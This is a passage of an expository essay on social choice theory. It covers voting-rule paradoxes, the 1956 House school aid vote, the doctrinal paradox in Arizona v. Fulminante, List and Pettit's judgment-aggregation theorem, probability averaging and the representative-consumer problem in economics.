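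| 3rd | Gym | Gym | Books |
| 4th | Classrooms | Dining hall | Gym |
| 5th | Dining hall | Art room | Art room |

The same rankings produce a different winner under each of three rules, even though votes between pairs of options produce no cycle. Under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, the art room wins with three votes. Under the Borda count, which here gives four points for a first place and none for a last, books win with 19 points to 17 for classrooms. In votes between two options at a time, classrooms beat every other option, winning 4 to 3 against the art room, books and the gym, and 5 to 2 against the dining hall.

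Saying that the board wants an art room leaves out that four of its seven members rank it last. Pairwise voting uses more of the members' rankings, but it ignores how far apart a member ranks two options. The Borda count, which also matters in training AI models on many people's ratings, violates independence because it takes into account how many other options a member ranks between the two.

Suppose the members learn that the gym would flood, and all move it to last place. Each member still ranks books and classrooms in the same order, but classrooms now win the Borda count by 20 points to 19. The three members in the first column, who prefer books to classrooms, can reverse this by insincerely leaving the gym in third place on their ballots. Classrooms then lose three points, and books win again. Preventing this kind of manipulation is one reason to want independence.

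The political scientist Gerry Mackie thinks the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. The independence condition excludes those opinions, but it also excludes opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. If many people ranked Nader between Gore and Bush, a defender of the Borda count would treat this as evidence of how far apart they placed the two. This evidence is weak, though, because the gap in a ranking depends on who else is running.

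### Was the House really caught in a cycle?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), William Riker concluded from results like these that election results are meaningless as statements of what the people want. He argued that a different rule or agenda could often have produced a different winner, and that outsiders usually can't tell whether the actual winner won because of people's preferences or because of manipulation. Riker still favored elections because they let voters remove officials.

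The school aid bill was Riker's first major historical example, and Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, disputes his account of it. Riker gave two versions. In the first, either the House had a genuine cycle or opponents of school aid voted for Powell's amendment just to sink the bill. If the third legislator in the table really preferred the original bill to the amended one, the original would beat both alternatives in honest votes, so the House would have had a clear favorite that lost because of strategic voting.

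Riker's second version drops the genuine cycle. He also had to explain why members who wanted both aid and desegregation didn't vote against the amendment to save the bill, and he answered that their constituents wouldn't have tolerated such a vote. But Mackie points out that when the same issues came up again in 1957, the same members did vote strategically against a desegregation amendment, which he thinks refutes the second version.

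Other critics doubt that the amendment caused the bill's defeat. The House never voted between the original bill and no bill, and if most southern Democrats opposed federal aid anyway, the original might have lost too. The best evidence comes from a whip count, an informal poll that party leaders take shortly before a vote (Evans, *Whip Counts*). Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found one for the school bill. It listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the original bill to pass easily.

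The whip count makes it more likely that the original bill had a majority, while the votes of 1957 cast doubt on Riker's explanation of why its supporters failed to save it, so Mackie and Evans could both be right. The members of 1957 had seen what happened the year before and may have learned from it. The cycle depends on how opponents of aid honestly ranked the two bills, and neither the whip count nor the 1957 votes show that.

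Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for similar cases in every recorded House vote from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on a final vote, 26 of which it had first amended by recorded vote. For each of the 26, they compared the coalitions on the amendment and on the final vote, using a standard method that places members on two scales according to their voting records. A killer amendment should bring in a second issue and so divide the House along a different line. Powell's amendment fit this pattern best, and seven other bills were possible cases. After reading about the debates on each, Finocchiaro and Jenkins concluded that Powell's amendment and those to four of the seven bills looked like real killer amendments.

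Five cases in 52 years is very few, but the search could find only cycles that had defeated a bill. Party leaders can keep a bill off the floor if they fear a killer amendment, and members can vote such an amendment down strategically. In both situations, members' preferences may form a cycle that doesn't appear in the record. But cycles among three options aren't common even in theory. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle.

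The rarity of cycles weakens Riker's argument but does not refute it, since the school board had three possible winners even without a cycle. But his conclusion is too strong, because even if the House did have a cycle in 1956, it would be true and informative that most members preferred the original bill to nothing. The House would have had no best option overall.

### Three ways out

One way to escape Arrow's theorem is to drop the requirement that a rule work for every profile. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities never cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the options on either side of it less the further away they are. Preferences about the minimum wage usually have this shape, which is why the median of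 the voters' favorite figures could beat every other figure.

The three legislators' preferences are not single-peaked. With three options, single-peakedness requires that nobody rank the middle one last, but each of the school options is some legislator's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's original example. Ordering the options from less aid to more would have worked if the dispute had been only about money, but Powell had added a second issue.

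Discussion might bring people closer to a shared line. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of citizens, have them discuss the issue with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, compared participants' rankings before and after such events and found that the rankings moved closer to single-peakedness. Participants could still disagree about which option was best, as long as more of them saw the options as lying along the same line.

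List and colleagues report that the increases were larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The first finding has a harmless explanation, since people have often sorted out their views on prominent issues before they arrive. But it also means that the evidence is weakest for disputes like the one over Powell's amendment. Critics of this approach add that agreeing on what a dispute is about can be nearly as hard as agreeing on the answer. To treat the school bill as a question about spending, Powell's supporters would have had to accept that segregation was a side issue.

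Another escape is to collect more information than rankings contain. Suppose the three legislators rate the options from 0 to 10:

| | Southern Democrat | Northern Democrat | Opponent of federal aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Amended bill | 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| No bill | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

These ratings match the rankings that produced the cycle, but totals can't form a cycle, and the original bill wins. But this result assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If the opponent of aid really feels twice as strongly as the others, his ratings should count double, and passing no bill wins with 24 points. Arrow thought that adding one person's satisfaction to another's made no sense, because each is "a psychic magnitude in his mind". Most people make rough comparisons, as when they judge that a hungry person wants a meal more than someone who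 has just eaten. However, legislators who know that stronger feelings carry more weight have a reason to exaggerate their own.

A more cautious method is to have voters grade each option with words such as "good" and "poor", then compare the options' median grades. This avoids adding up voters' feelings, but voters must still mean roughly the same thing by "good".

### Can Congress intend anything?

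Judges applying an unclear law often ask what Congress intended. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called legislative intent an oxymoron because he thought Congress as a whole has no intention for judges to find. Members have their own intentions, but Arrow's theorem gives no reason to expect these to combine into a consistent set. If majorities cycle, the law that passed may have done so only because of the agenda, since some majority would have preferred a different one.

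The roll-call record describes the amendment as denying funds to any *state* that failed to comply with the Supreme Court, but in March The Harvard Crimson had described it as applying to any school *district* that refused. If the amended school bill had become law and one county in Virginia had kept its schools segregated, it is unclear whether the whole state would have lost its money. The 225 members who voted for the amendment probably didn't all have the same answer in mind, since some wanted desegregation and others wanted no federal aid at all.

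Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast replied to such doubts in *Legislative Intent* (1994). They argued that a judge should look at the coalition that enacted the law, especially the members whose votes were needed to pass it. What these members said about a bill is better evidence when they had something to lose by misleading their colleagues. In the school case, the judge would give little weight to anyone who voted for the amendment to defeat the bill. The members of this smaller coalition can still disagree about Virginia.

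The legal philosopher Richard Ekins, in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), rejects the idea that a legislature's intent is a sum of its members' wishes. In his account, members share the aim of making law by an agreed procedure, and when they pass a bill, they jointly adopt the proposal in front of them. Their reasons may differ, and some may even think the law is bad. In a majority cycle, members disagree about which proposal is better, but they can still agree about what each proposal would do.

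This is a good answer to Shepsle when the meaning of a proposal was clear to everyone who voted on it. Powell's allies and opponents both understood that his amendment would withhold money from states that defied the Court. The case of the Virginia county is harder, because many members may never have thought about a situation like it. Ekins would have the judge work out which reading makes the most sense of the proposal members had before them. A follower of Shepsle could reply that this is a reasonable way to decide the case, but that the answer comes from the judge.

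## A Supreme Court confession case: when reasons and verdict come apart

Appellate judges publish the reasons for their votes, which members of Congress don't have to do, so readers can check whether a court's decision follows from what its judges think. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the decision followed from the majority answer to each legal question, but most of the justices, going by their own answers, would have decided the case the other way.

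In 1983 Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison in New York, where another inmate, Anthony Sarivola, heard a rumor that he had killed a child in Arizona. Sarivola, a paid FBI informant posing as a gangster, offered to protect Fulminante from the other prisoners, but only if Fulminante told him the truth. Fulminante then admitted murdering his eleven-year-old stepdaughter. After his release he reportedly confessed again, to Sarivola's fiancée, Donna. An Arizona jury heard about both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial without the first confession, and the state appealed.

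### Nine justices, three questions

The justices disagreed about whether Sarivola's offer made the confession coerced. Byron White, writing for five of them, called the question close but found that Fulminante had faced a credible threat of violence unless he confessed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that Fulminante had formally agreed before the trial that he never showed fear of other inmates or asked for Sarivola's protection.

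If the confession was coerced, the Court had to decide whether using it could ever be a *harmless error*, meaning that a court could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the conviction. Rehnquist, writing for a different majority of five, held that it could. He thought a court can weigh a wrongly admitted confession against the rest of the evidence, whereas a biased judge affects the whole trial. White and three others would have overturned any conviction that rested even partly on a coerced confession.

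The Court still had to decide whether the error was harmless in this case. Rehnquist thought it was, because the jury had also heard the second, more detailed confession. White answered that each confession had made the other more believable. The second came from Donna Sarivola, who testified that a man she had never met before described a brutal murder in reply to a casual question. Her husband didn't tell the authorities about it for more than a year.

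The table shows how the justices answered, going by the parts of the opinions that each of them joined.

| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
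| Souter | No | Yes | No stated view | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–4) | Yes (5–4) | No (5–3) | No (5–4) |

Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and the error of admitting it was not harmless. A majority of the justices accepted each point, but only four accepted both. Antonin Scalia thought the confession was coerced but the error was harmless, and Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was damaging but voluntary.

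If each justice had voted for the outcome their own reasoning supported, the conviction would have stood, five to four. Kennedy instead wrote that his view of the coercion question did not command a majority, and that he would accept the majority's finding to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. Since he also thought the error was not harmless, he voted for a new trial.

White's group adapted to the majority too. Its members thought that a coerced confession could never be harmless, so in their view there was no need to ask whether this one was. They asked because five colleagues had ruled that it mattered. Justice Souter did not answer the question, so if White's group had not answered it either, three justices would have called the error harmless and only Kennedy would have disagreed. The majority answers would then have supported the conviction. When a court decides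 a case question by question, the outcome can thus depend on whether judges answer questions that they consider irrelevant.

### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993) had already studied this pattern, which they call the *doctrinal paradox* in *The One and the Many*. In their standard example, three judges decide a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

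| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges would vote directly on liability, and the defendant would win. Under a *premise-based procedure*, they would vote separately on the contract and the breach, then apply the law to the results, and the defendant would lose. *Fulminante* has the same structure if we treat the two questions about harmlessness as one.

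Appellate courts usually count votes on the outcome. *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) explains that a litigant can therefore lose in the Supreme Court even though majorities agree with them on every issue, and reports that this has happened many times. This conclusion-based procedure ignores the judges' reasons, so its results are hard to apply to later cases. A lower court reading the opinions in the contract case would learn that most judges found a contract, most found a breach, and the defendant owed nothing.

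A premise-based procedure ignores what members conclude from their own premises, so it can produce a result that they all reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore passes by two votes to one, and the procedure approves giving up the pay rise even though all three employees oppose it.

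This violates the unanimity condition, but that may be less damaging here than in a choice of policy. Each employee opposes the sacrifice because of a belief that the other two consider false. If the majority is right about all three claims, all three employees are wrong to oppose the sacrifice.

The difference between wanting something and judging something to be true is central to *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004). Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Lisa prefers the food at the rib restaurant and wants to go there. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is nearby. Two of the three would choose based on food quality, and two think the rib restaurant's food is better, so a premise-based procedure would send them there. But Patricia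 and Jane both want the bistro, and it would be bizarre to overrule Jane because the others don't share her reason. Kornhauser and Sager think a group usually doesn't need to examine its members' reasons when the question is what they want.

For judgments of fact, they argue that neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose a judge is 60 percent sure there was a contract and 60 percent sure the defendant's conduct was a breach, and the two questions are unrelated. She should be only 36 percent sure that both are true. If all three judges are like her, they will vote unanimously for each premise, although each thinks the defendant is probably not liable.

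The procedures also tend to make different mistakes. A judge who finds the defendant liable must accept both premises, so whenever a majority votes for liability, there is also a majority for each premise. A premise-based procedure will therefore find defendants liable at least as often as a conclusion-based one. It clears fewer defendants who are liable but condemns more who are not. Which mistake is worse depends on the case. In 1993 Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges faced with the paradox discuss the two procedures and take a "metavote" on which to use, a choice Kennedy in effect made alone in *Fulminante*.

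### List and Pettit's theorem

The economist's version of this problem, Arrow's theorem, concerns rankings of options. List and Pettit proved a similar result for yes-or-no judgments about connected claims. They assume that each member's judgments are *complete* (for every claim, the member accepts either it or its negation), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the member also accepts whatever follows from the accepted claims). The group's judgments must have the same three properties, and the aggregation rule must meet three conditions:

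- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible profile of such judgments.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

The theorem is that no rule can do all this for a group of two or more people if the claims include two separate ones, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

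The contract case proves it for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a claim depends only on how many people accept it, so the group must treat claims with equal support alike. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two deny that there was both a contract and a breach. The group must therefore accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of each, so it again contradicts itself by accepting that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both.

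We can extend the proof to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both the contract and the breach and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so their support stays equal. With an even number of judges, an equal split over "contract and breach" is enough, because the claim and its negation then have the same support.

Systematicity is the most demanding condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge. A premise-based procedure violates it by treating liability differently from the other two questions. This is reasonable for a court because the law determines which questions are the premises, but other groups often have no such guide. In the workplace, someone who is certain that the pay sacrifice is a mistake could reasonably infer that the danger is less serious than it looked, and so treat the group's conclusion as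 a premise.

List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid the problem. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members have views that fit a single scale, such as left to right, because the middle member then agrees with the majority on every question. The justices in *Fulminante* did not fit such a scale. On coercion, Scalia sided with White and Kennedy with Rehnquist, but on whether the error was harmless, Scalia sided with Rehnquist and Kennedy with White.

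A group can also require more than a bare majority. If it votes on *k* claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, it will never contradict itself if it accepts only claims that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. With three claims, that means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted claim, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. But under this rule the group often has no view. In the contract case, no answer has the support of more than two thirds of the judges, so the court could not decide anything.

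### Views that most members don't hold

From these results, List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to act on consistent views must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject. Their example is a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending.

Suppose the party has three members and can afford either promise, but not both, without cutting other spending. One member wants to keep both promises and make the cuts. Another wants only the lower taxes, and the third wants only the defense spending. Each promise has a two-to-one majority, but so does leaving other spending alone. The party must therefore break a promise or adopt spending cuts that only one member favors. If it keeps both promises, an observer who asked the members about spending cuts would get the party's position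 wrong.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, quotes their claim that on some matters a group agent's attitudes "are not a systematic function of the attitudes of members". List and Pettit mean that the members can notice a conflict among the group's commitments and decide which to revise. They don't think anything exists in the group apart from its members and the way they are organized. In the *straw-vote procedure* they describe, members vote on a new issue, check the result against the group's earlier decisions and, if there is a conflict, vote on how to resolve it. The party could use this procedure to choose between breaking one of its promises and making the cuts.

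Flanagan thinks the theorem supports a different conclusion. We usually learn what a person intends from what she tells us, without needing to know how her brain produced the intention. But a group can't report its own intentions. A spokesperson can report them only by finding out what the members think and knowing a rule for turning their attitudes into a group intention. So we can identify a group intention only if a rule derives it from members' attitudes. Since the rules that people actually use can't guarantee that a group's intentions fit its beliefs, Flanagan concludes that groups are less rational than individuals, not that group attitudes are independent of any rule.

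Flanagan finds support in how people talk about courts. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Lawyers still treat that result as the Court's decision. Flanagan would require a group's preferences to be free of cycles, but not that its decisions follow from its beliefs. He also argues that a straw-vote procedure of the kind List and Pettit describe is itself a rule and can fail, because majorities may form a cycle over which commitment to revise.

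The published opinions in *Fulminante* give Flanagan some support. White's opinion is the opinion of the Court in three of its parts and a dissent in the other, and readers can tell which is which only by counting the justices who joined each part. But counting the justices' own conclusions about the conviction would have left it in place. The Court's decision fit its findings because Kennedy considered what the Court as a whole had found and adjusted his vote. This is close to what List and Pettit have in mind, although it depended on one justice's choice, which no rule of the Court required.

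*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) raises a separate objection. It doesn't follow that facts about a group are hard to reduce to, or predict from, facts about its members, even if the group must often believe what few of them believe and its belief about one claim depends on their views about others. This seems right for the contract case, since anyone who knew all the judges' answers and that the court used a premise-based procedure could predict its verdict. However, List and Pettit's results show that a poll of the judges on liability alone would not be enough to predict it.

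### Why this doesn't help an unorganized group

Suppose a survey finds that most young people think rents are too high, and that most think a cap would lower them without serious harm. They all agree that a cap would be justified if both claims were true, yet most of them oppose a cap. Each respondent can be consistent, as in the contract case. One campaigner could accurately report that young people oppose a cap, and another could argue that young people's beliefs commit them to supporting it.

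A court could settle such a conflict by following a procedure, or a judge could accept his colleagues' finding, as Kennedy did. Young people have no meeting where they could notice the conflict, no colleagues whose findings they have agreed to accept, and no joint promises that could bind them later. List points out that inconsistent majority answers in opinion polls are unsurprising, because the group polled isn't an agent. The second campaigner has applied a premise-based procedure on young people's behalf and has also decided which of their opinions count as premises.

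Hart's *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups* (2017) proposes a method that might seem to avoid this problem. Hart imagines a Steward, a rational person whose only evidence is the honest testimony of all the group's members. If the members have equal standing, the group's attitudes are those the Steward could rationally form. Hart avoids the impossibility theorems because the Steward doesn't have to combine votes by a formula.

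Asking what a sensible person would conclude from everyone's testimony is a good way to approach a question of fact, such as whether rent caps reduce building. But young people may never have drawn that conclusion themselves, even though it is based on what they say. A tenants' union could appoint a Steward and agree to accept the Steward's conclusions. Without such an agreement, the Steward is one more adviser whose views young people are free to reject.

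### Averaging probabilities

Yes-or-no judgments leave out how confident people are. One way to try to avoid the paradox is to ask each member for a probability and take the mean. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show in *Groupthink* that this leads to a different inconsistency when the members learn something new.

Their example is the board of a company called Acme, which is considering investments in an anvil factory and a balloon factory. The board has two equal blocs. One gives anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Everyone agrees that the success of one factory has no bearing on the success of the other. Multiplying these chances gives each bloc's probability for every combination:

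| | Pro-anvil bloc | Pro-balloon bloc | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 4/18 | 4/18 | 4/18 |
| Only anvils succeed | 8/18 | 2/18 | 5/18 |
| Only balloons succeed | 2/18 | 8/18 | 5/18 |
| Both fail | 4/18 | 4/18 | 4/18 |

Now the anvil factory fails. If the board updates the mean probabilities, only the last two rows remain possible, and the chance that balloons succeed is 5/9. If the blocs update separately, the pro-anvil bloc still gives balloons a 1/3 chance and the pro-balloon bloc still gives them 2/3, so the new mean is 1/2. The board's probability therefore depends on whether it averages the blocs' views before or after they learn of the failure.

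The two answers differ because the anvil factory's failure is also evidence about which bloc is the better forecaster. The pro-balloon bloc had given that failure a probability of 2/3, twice the other bloc's figure. Averaging first and then updating therefore gives the pro-balloon bloc twice the weight, while updating first and then averaging keeps the blocs equal.

A stockbroker can exploit a board that always averages its members' current probabilities. Before the anvil factory's result is known, she charges $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two factories succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of this at 5/9, so the board expects to gain about $560 and accepts. The anvil factory then fails, and she charges $18,000 for a second bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for this is 1/2, so it expects to gain $500 and accepts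 again. It has now paid $38,000, and exactly one of the bets will pay out, so it is certain to lose $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, a matching second bet on balloons would have guaranteed the same loss. No director would have accepted the second bet in both cases, because the pro-anvil bloc would have wanted it only if anvils failed and the pro-balloon bloc only if they succeeded.

Russell and colleagues examine *geometric averaging* as one remedy. For two blocs, this means multiplying their probabilities for each combination, taking the square root, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Averaging before updating on new evidence gives the same answer as averaging after. In Acme's case, all four combinations get probability 1/4, and after anvils fail, the chance that balloons succeed is 1/2 in either order.

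But geometric averaging gives a probability of only 1/2 that exactly one factory will succeed, although every director thinks it is 5/9. The board would therefore refuse the first bet, which every member considers good. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can give the same result whether views are combined before or after taking evidence into account, treat all members alike, treat all possible outcomes alike, and always adopt a probability on which everyone agrees.

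## The representative consumer: a stand-in who can prefer what everyone rejects

Many economic models replace all of a country's households with one *representative consumer*, an imagined person who buys what all the households buy in total. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, trace the idea to the economists Francis Edgeworth and Alfred Marshall in the late nineteenth century. It became standard after 1976, when Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may not hold once a new policy changes how people behave. Economists responded by building their models from individual choices, and one individual is much easier to model than millions.

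Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives a further reason why economists use a representative consumer. Economists who compare an economy before and after a policy want only one set of prices at which supply equals demand, and they want prices to return to it after a disturbance. An economy with a single textbook consumer has both properties, but one with many different consumers may have neither.

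Suppose Rosa and Tom each have $100, and Rosa spends all of hers on coffee while Tom spends all of his on tea. Whatever the prices, half of their combined $200 goes on coffee and half on tea. One person with $200 who always split it equally between the two drinks would buy the same amounts, so this person is their representative consumer. Neither Rosa nor Tom resembles this person, but that is less of a problem than it was for the Air Force's nonexistent average man, because a coffee importer needs to know only the total.

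### The Gorman condition

Suppose a tax takes $50 from Tom and gives it to Rosa. Their combined income is still $200, so the representative would still spend $100 on coffee, but Tom and Rosa now spend $150 on it. A transfer between a second pair, Uma and Victor, wouldn't change their total spending on coffee, because at current prices Victor spends 30 cents of every dollar on it and Uma spends $20 plus 30 cents of every dollar.

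| | Coffee spending with $100 each | After $50 moves to the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Tom | 100 + 0 = 100 | 150 + 0 = 150 |
| Uma and Victor | 50 + 30 = 80 | 65 + 15 = 80 |

Uma likes coffee more than Victor does, but an extra dollar adds 30 cents to coffee spending whichever of them receives it. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that total demand is independent of how people divide their income only if this is true of every good at all prices. In symbols, person *i*, with income w<sub>i</sub>, must buy an amount

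x<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub>(p) + β(p)w<sub>i</sub>

of each good at prices p. The first term can differ from person to person, but β has no subscript, because everyone must respond to an extra dollar in the same way. Adding up these amounts gives the sum of the α<sub>i</sub> plus β times total income, so the division of income drops out.

Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, states the same condition in terms of satisfaction. The most satisfaction person *i* can get from income w<sub>i</sub> at prices p must have the form a<sub>i</sub>(p) + b(p)w<sub>i</sub>, where b is the same for everyone.

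Real people rarely meet this condition. A poor family is likely to spend more of an extra $100 on food than a rich one. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, write that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". A common workaround is to assume that income is divided by a fixed rule and to ignore pure transfers. Rosa and Tom then have a representative as long as their incomes stay equal.

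Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give a formula for populations in which each person would buy goods in the same proportions at any level of income, a property that economists call *homothetic* preferences. Let E<sub>i</sub>(p) be what it costs person *i* to buy one unit of satisfaction, and let s<sub>i</sub> be that person's share of total income. The representative's cost E(p) is then given by

ln E(p) = Σ s<sub>i</sub> ln E<sub>i</sub>(p).

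For Rosa and Tom, E is the square root of the product of the coffee and tea prices. After the $50 transfer, Rosa has three quarters of the income, so coffee gets three quarters of the weight. The new representative has different preferences, although Rosa's and Tom's own preferences haven't changed.

### How little total demand has to resemble a person's

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied economies in which people get their income by selling goods they own. They proved that total demand inherits only three properties from individual demand: it changes continuously with prices, people spend exactly what they earn, and only relative prices matter. Otherwise it can behave in almost any way, so consumers who each choose consistently can together choose bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, then choose B at different prices when they could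 have afforded A.

Kirman reports that he and Karl-Josef Koch found that total demand can still take any such form even when everyone has identical preferences and nearly the same income. By contrast, Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if preferences are spread out widely enough, total demand approaches that of a single well-behaved consumer, even if the individuals don't choose consistently and merely stay within their budgets. But as Kirman notes, this consumer does not represent any of them in a meaningful way.

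### Kirman's four objections

Kirman concluded that the representative consumer "deserves a decent burial". His first objection was that there is no plausible justification for assuming that a crowd behaves like one rational person.

He then argued that a representative who fits the data today may respond to a new policy differently from the people it replaces. In one of his examples, a new rule limits buying shares with borrowed money. The rule affects only some investors, so a representative investor who fits the market before the rule would differ from one who fits it afterwards. This is awkward for a method that became popular because of Lucas's warning about new policies.

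Kirman's third objection is that the representative can prefer one situation to another when everyone it represents has the opposite preference. His last is that when a model with a representative consumer fails a test against data, the cause may be either its theory of behavior or the assumption that one person can stand in for everyone. For example, one theory holds that people spend according to the income they expect in the long run, but total consumption in the United States responds less to changes in income than the theory predicts for a single consumer. Richard Clarida reproduced this pattern with a model in which people of different ages all follow the theory.

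Economists can try to keep the single consumer by giving it more complicated preferences, but these may be unlike anybody's. Jackson and Yariv consider people who each have a constant degree of caution about risk, measured by a number from 0 (no caution) upward. Suppose a representative judges a reward shared by two people, whose numbers are 0.2 and 0.8, and gives them equal weight. By Jackson and Yariv's formula, the representative's number is 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit and about 0.24 when it is 100, so its caution changes with the size of the reward, although neither person's does. Jackson and Yariv also prove that when each person has a separate share, a representative of the same type as the population exists only if satisfaction rises in a straight line with consumption, which economists almost never assume.

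### A representative who disagrees with everyone

Kirman's third objection comes from the economist Michael Jerison, who produced the first numerical example in 1984. The conflict in that example was tiny, since a payment of less than 0.5 percent of total income would have removed it. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997), Jerison constructed an example with a much larger conflict.

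Two consumers have equal incomes and buy two goods. Their representative buys exactly what the two buy together at every level of prices and total income, so no data on total purchases could show that the representative was the wrong one.

Let each consumer begin with $100, when both goods cost $1. The price of the first good then doubles, and each consumer's income rises to $140. Jerison's formulas give these purchases, rounded to whole units:

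| | Before (first good, second good) | After (first good, second good) | Income needed to make up for the price rise | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | 81, 19 | 0, 140 | $175 | Before |
| Consumer 2 | 75, 25 | 0, 140 | $175 | Before |
| Representative, per person | 78, 22 | 0, 140 | $112 | After |

Each consumer needs $175 to be as well off as before, so $140 leaves both worse off. Their representative needs only $112 per person, so $140 makes it better off. Any income between $112 and $175 per person would produce the same disagreement.

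We can see how this happens by raising the price one cent at a time. The compensation a person needs for a small price rise is roughly the rise times the number of units they buy. For the first cent, consumer 1 needs 81 cents and consumer 2 needs 75. The representative, who buys the average amount, needs 78. If both consumers receive 78 cents, consumer 1 gets 3 cents too little.

In this example, people who fall even a little below their original standard of living soon buy much less of the first good. As the price rises, consumer 1 cuts back. This lowers the average amount bought, and therefore the representative's next compensation. Soon the compensation is too little for consumer 2 as well, who also cuts back. When the price reaches about $1.20, both have almost stopped buying the first good. Further price rises then barely affect the representative, so it needs hardly any more compensation.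 The real consumers are below their original standard of living and would need far more money to return to it.

$175 is about 1.56 times $112, so the real consumers need 56 percent more income than their representative does. The abstract of the Albany version of Jerison's paper gives 50 percent, but the full 1997 text contains the calculation for 56 percent, and the revision with the same title (Jerison 2006) keeps that number.

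The unanimity condition therefore fails here even though the summary fits the group's total behavior perfectly. Unlike the three employees who opposed giving up their pay rise, the two consumers can't be wrong about a fact, since the question is only which situation they prefer.

Kirman illustrates the conflict with a simpler diagram of two people and two budgets. Jerison points out that the representative in this diagram matches total purchases only at those two budgets, so more data might show that it doesn't match the group's purchases in general, which cannot happen in his own example.

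The representative can contradict everyone only when its preference doesn't follow directly from what the group could afford and chose not to buy. If total income in situation A would more than pay for everything people buy in situation B, then at least one person in A could afford their own B purchases with money left over, and so must prefer A.

### When the conflict disappears

If consumers meet the Gorman condition, the representative cannot disagree with all of them. Oyama shows that the representative's satisfaction is then the sum of everyone's, so a change that makes everyone better off must also make the representative better off.

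The conflict also disappears if a planner always redistributes income in the best way according to a *social welfare function*, a rule that scores situations by how well off each person is. Total demand is then that of a representative consumer with the planner's preferences. Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023), the published version of his 1984 paper, shows that total demand can also look like one person's choices when the division of income isn't the best one by any social welfare function. So an economist who finds that a representative consumer fits the data can't infer that anything in the economy is balancing people's interests.

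The 2023 paper also gives conditions under which that inference is nearly safe. The main one, which applies to a planner who adds up a score for each person, is that the combined demand of every *pair* of consumers must have a symmetry that an individual's demand always has. After compensation for the price changes, a small rise in the price of tea affects coffee purchases exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects tea purchases. The whole population's demand can have this symmetry even when some pairs' demand does not.

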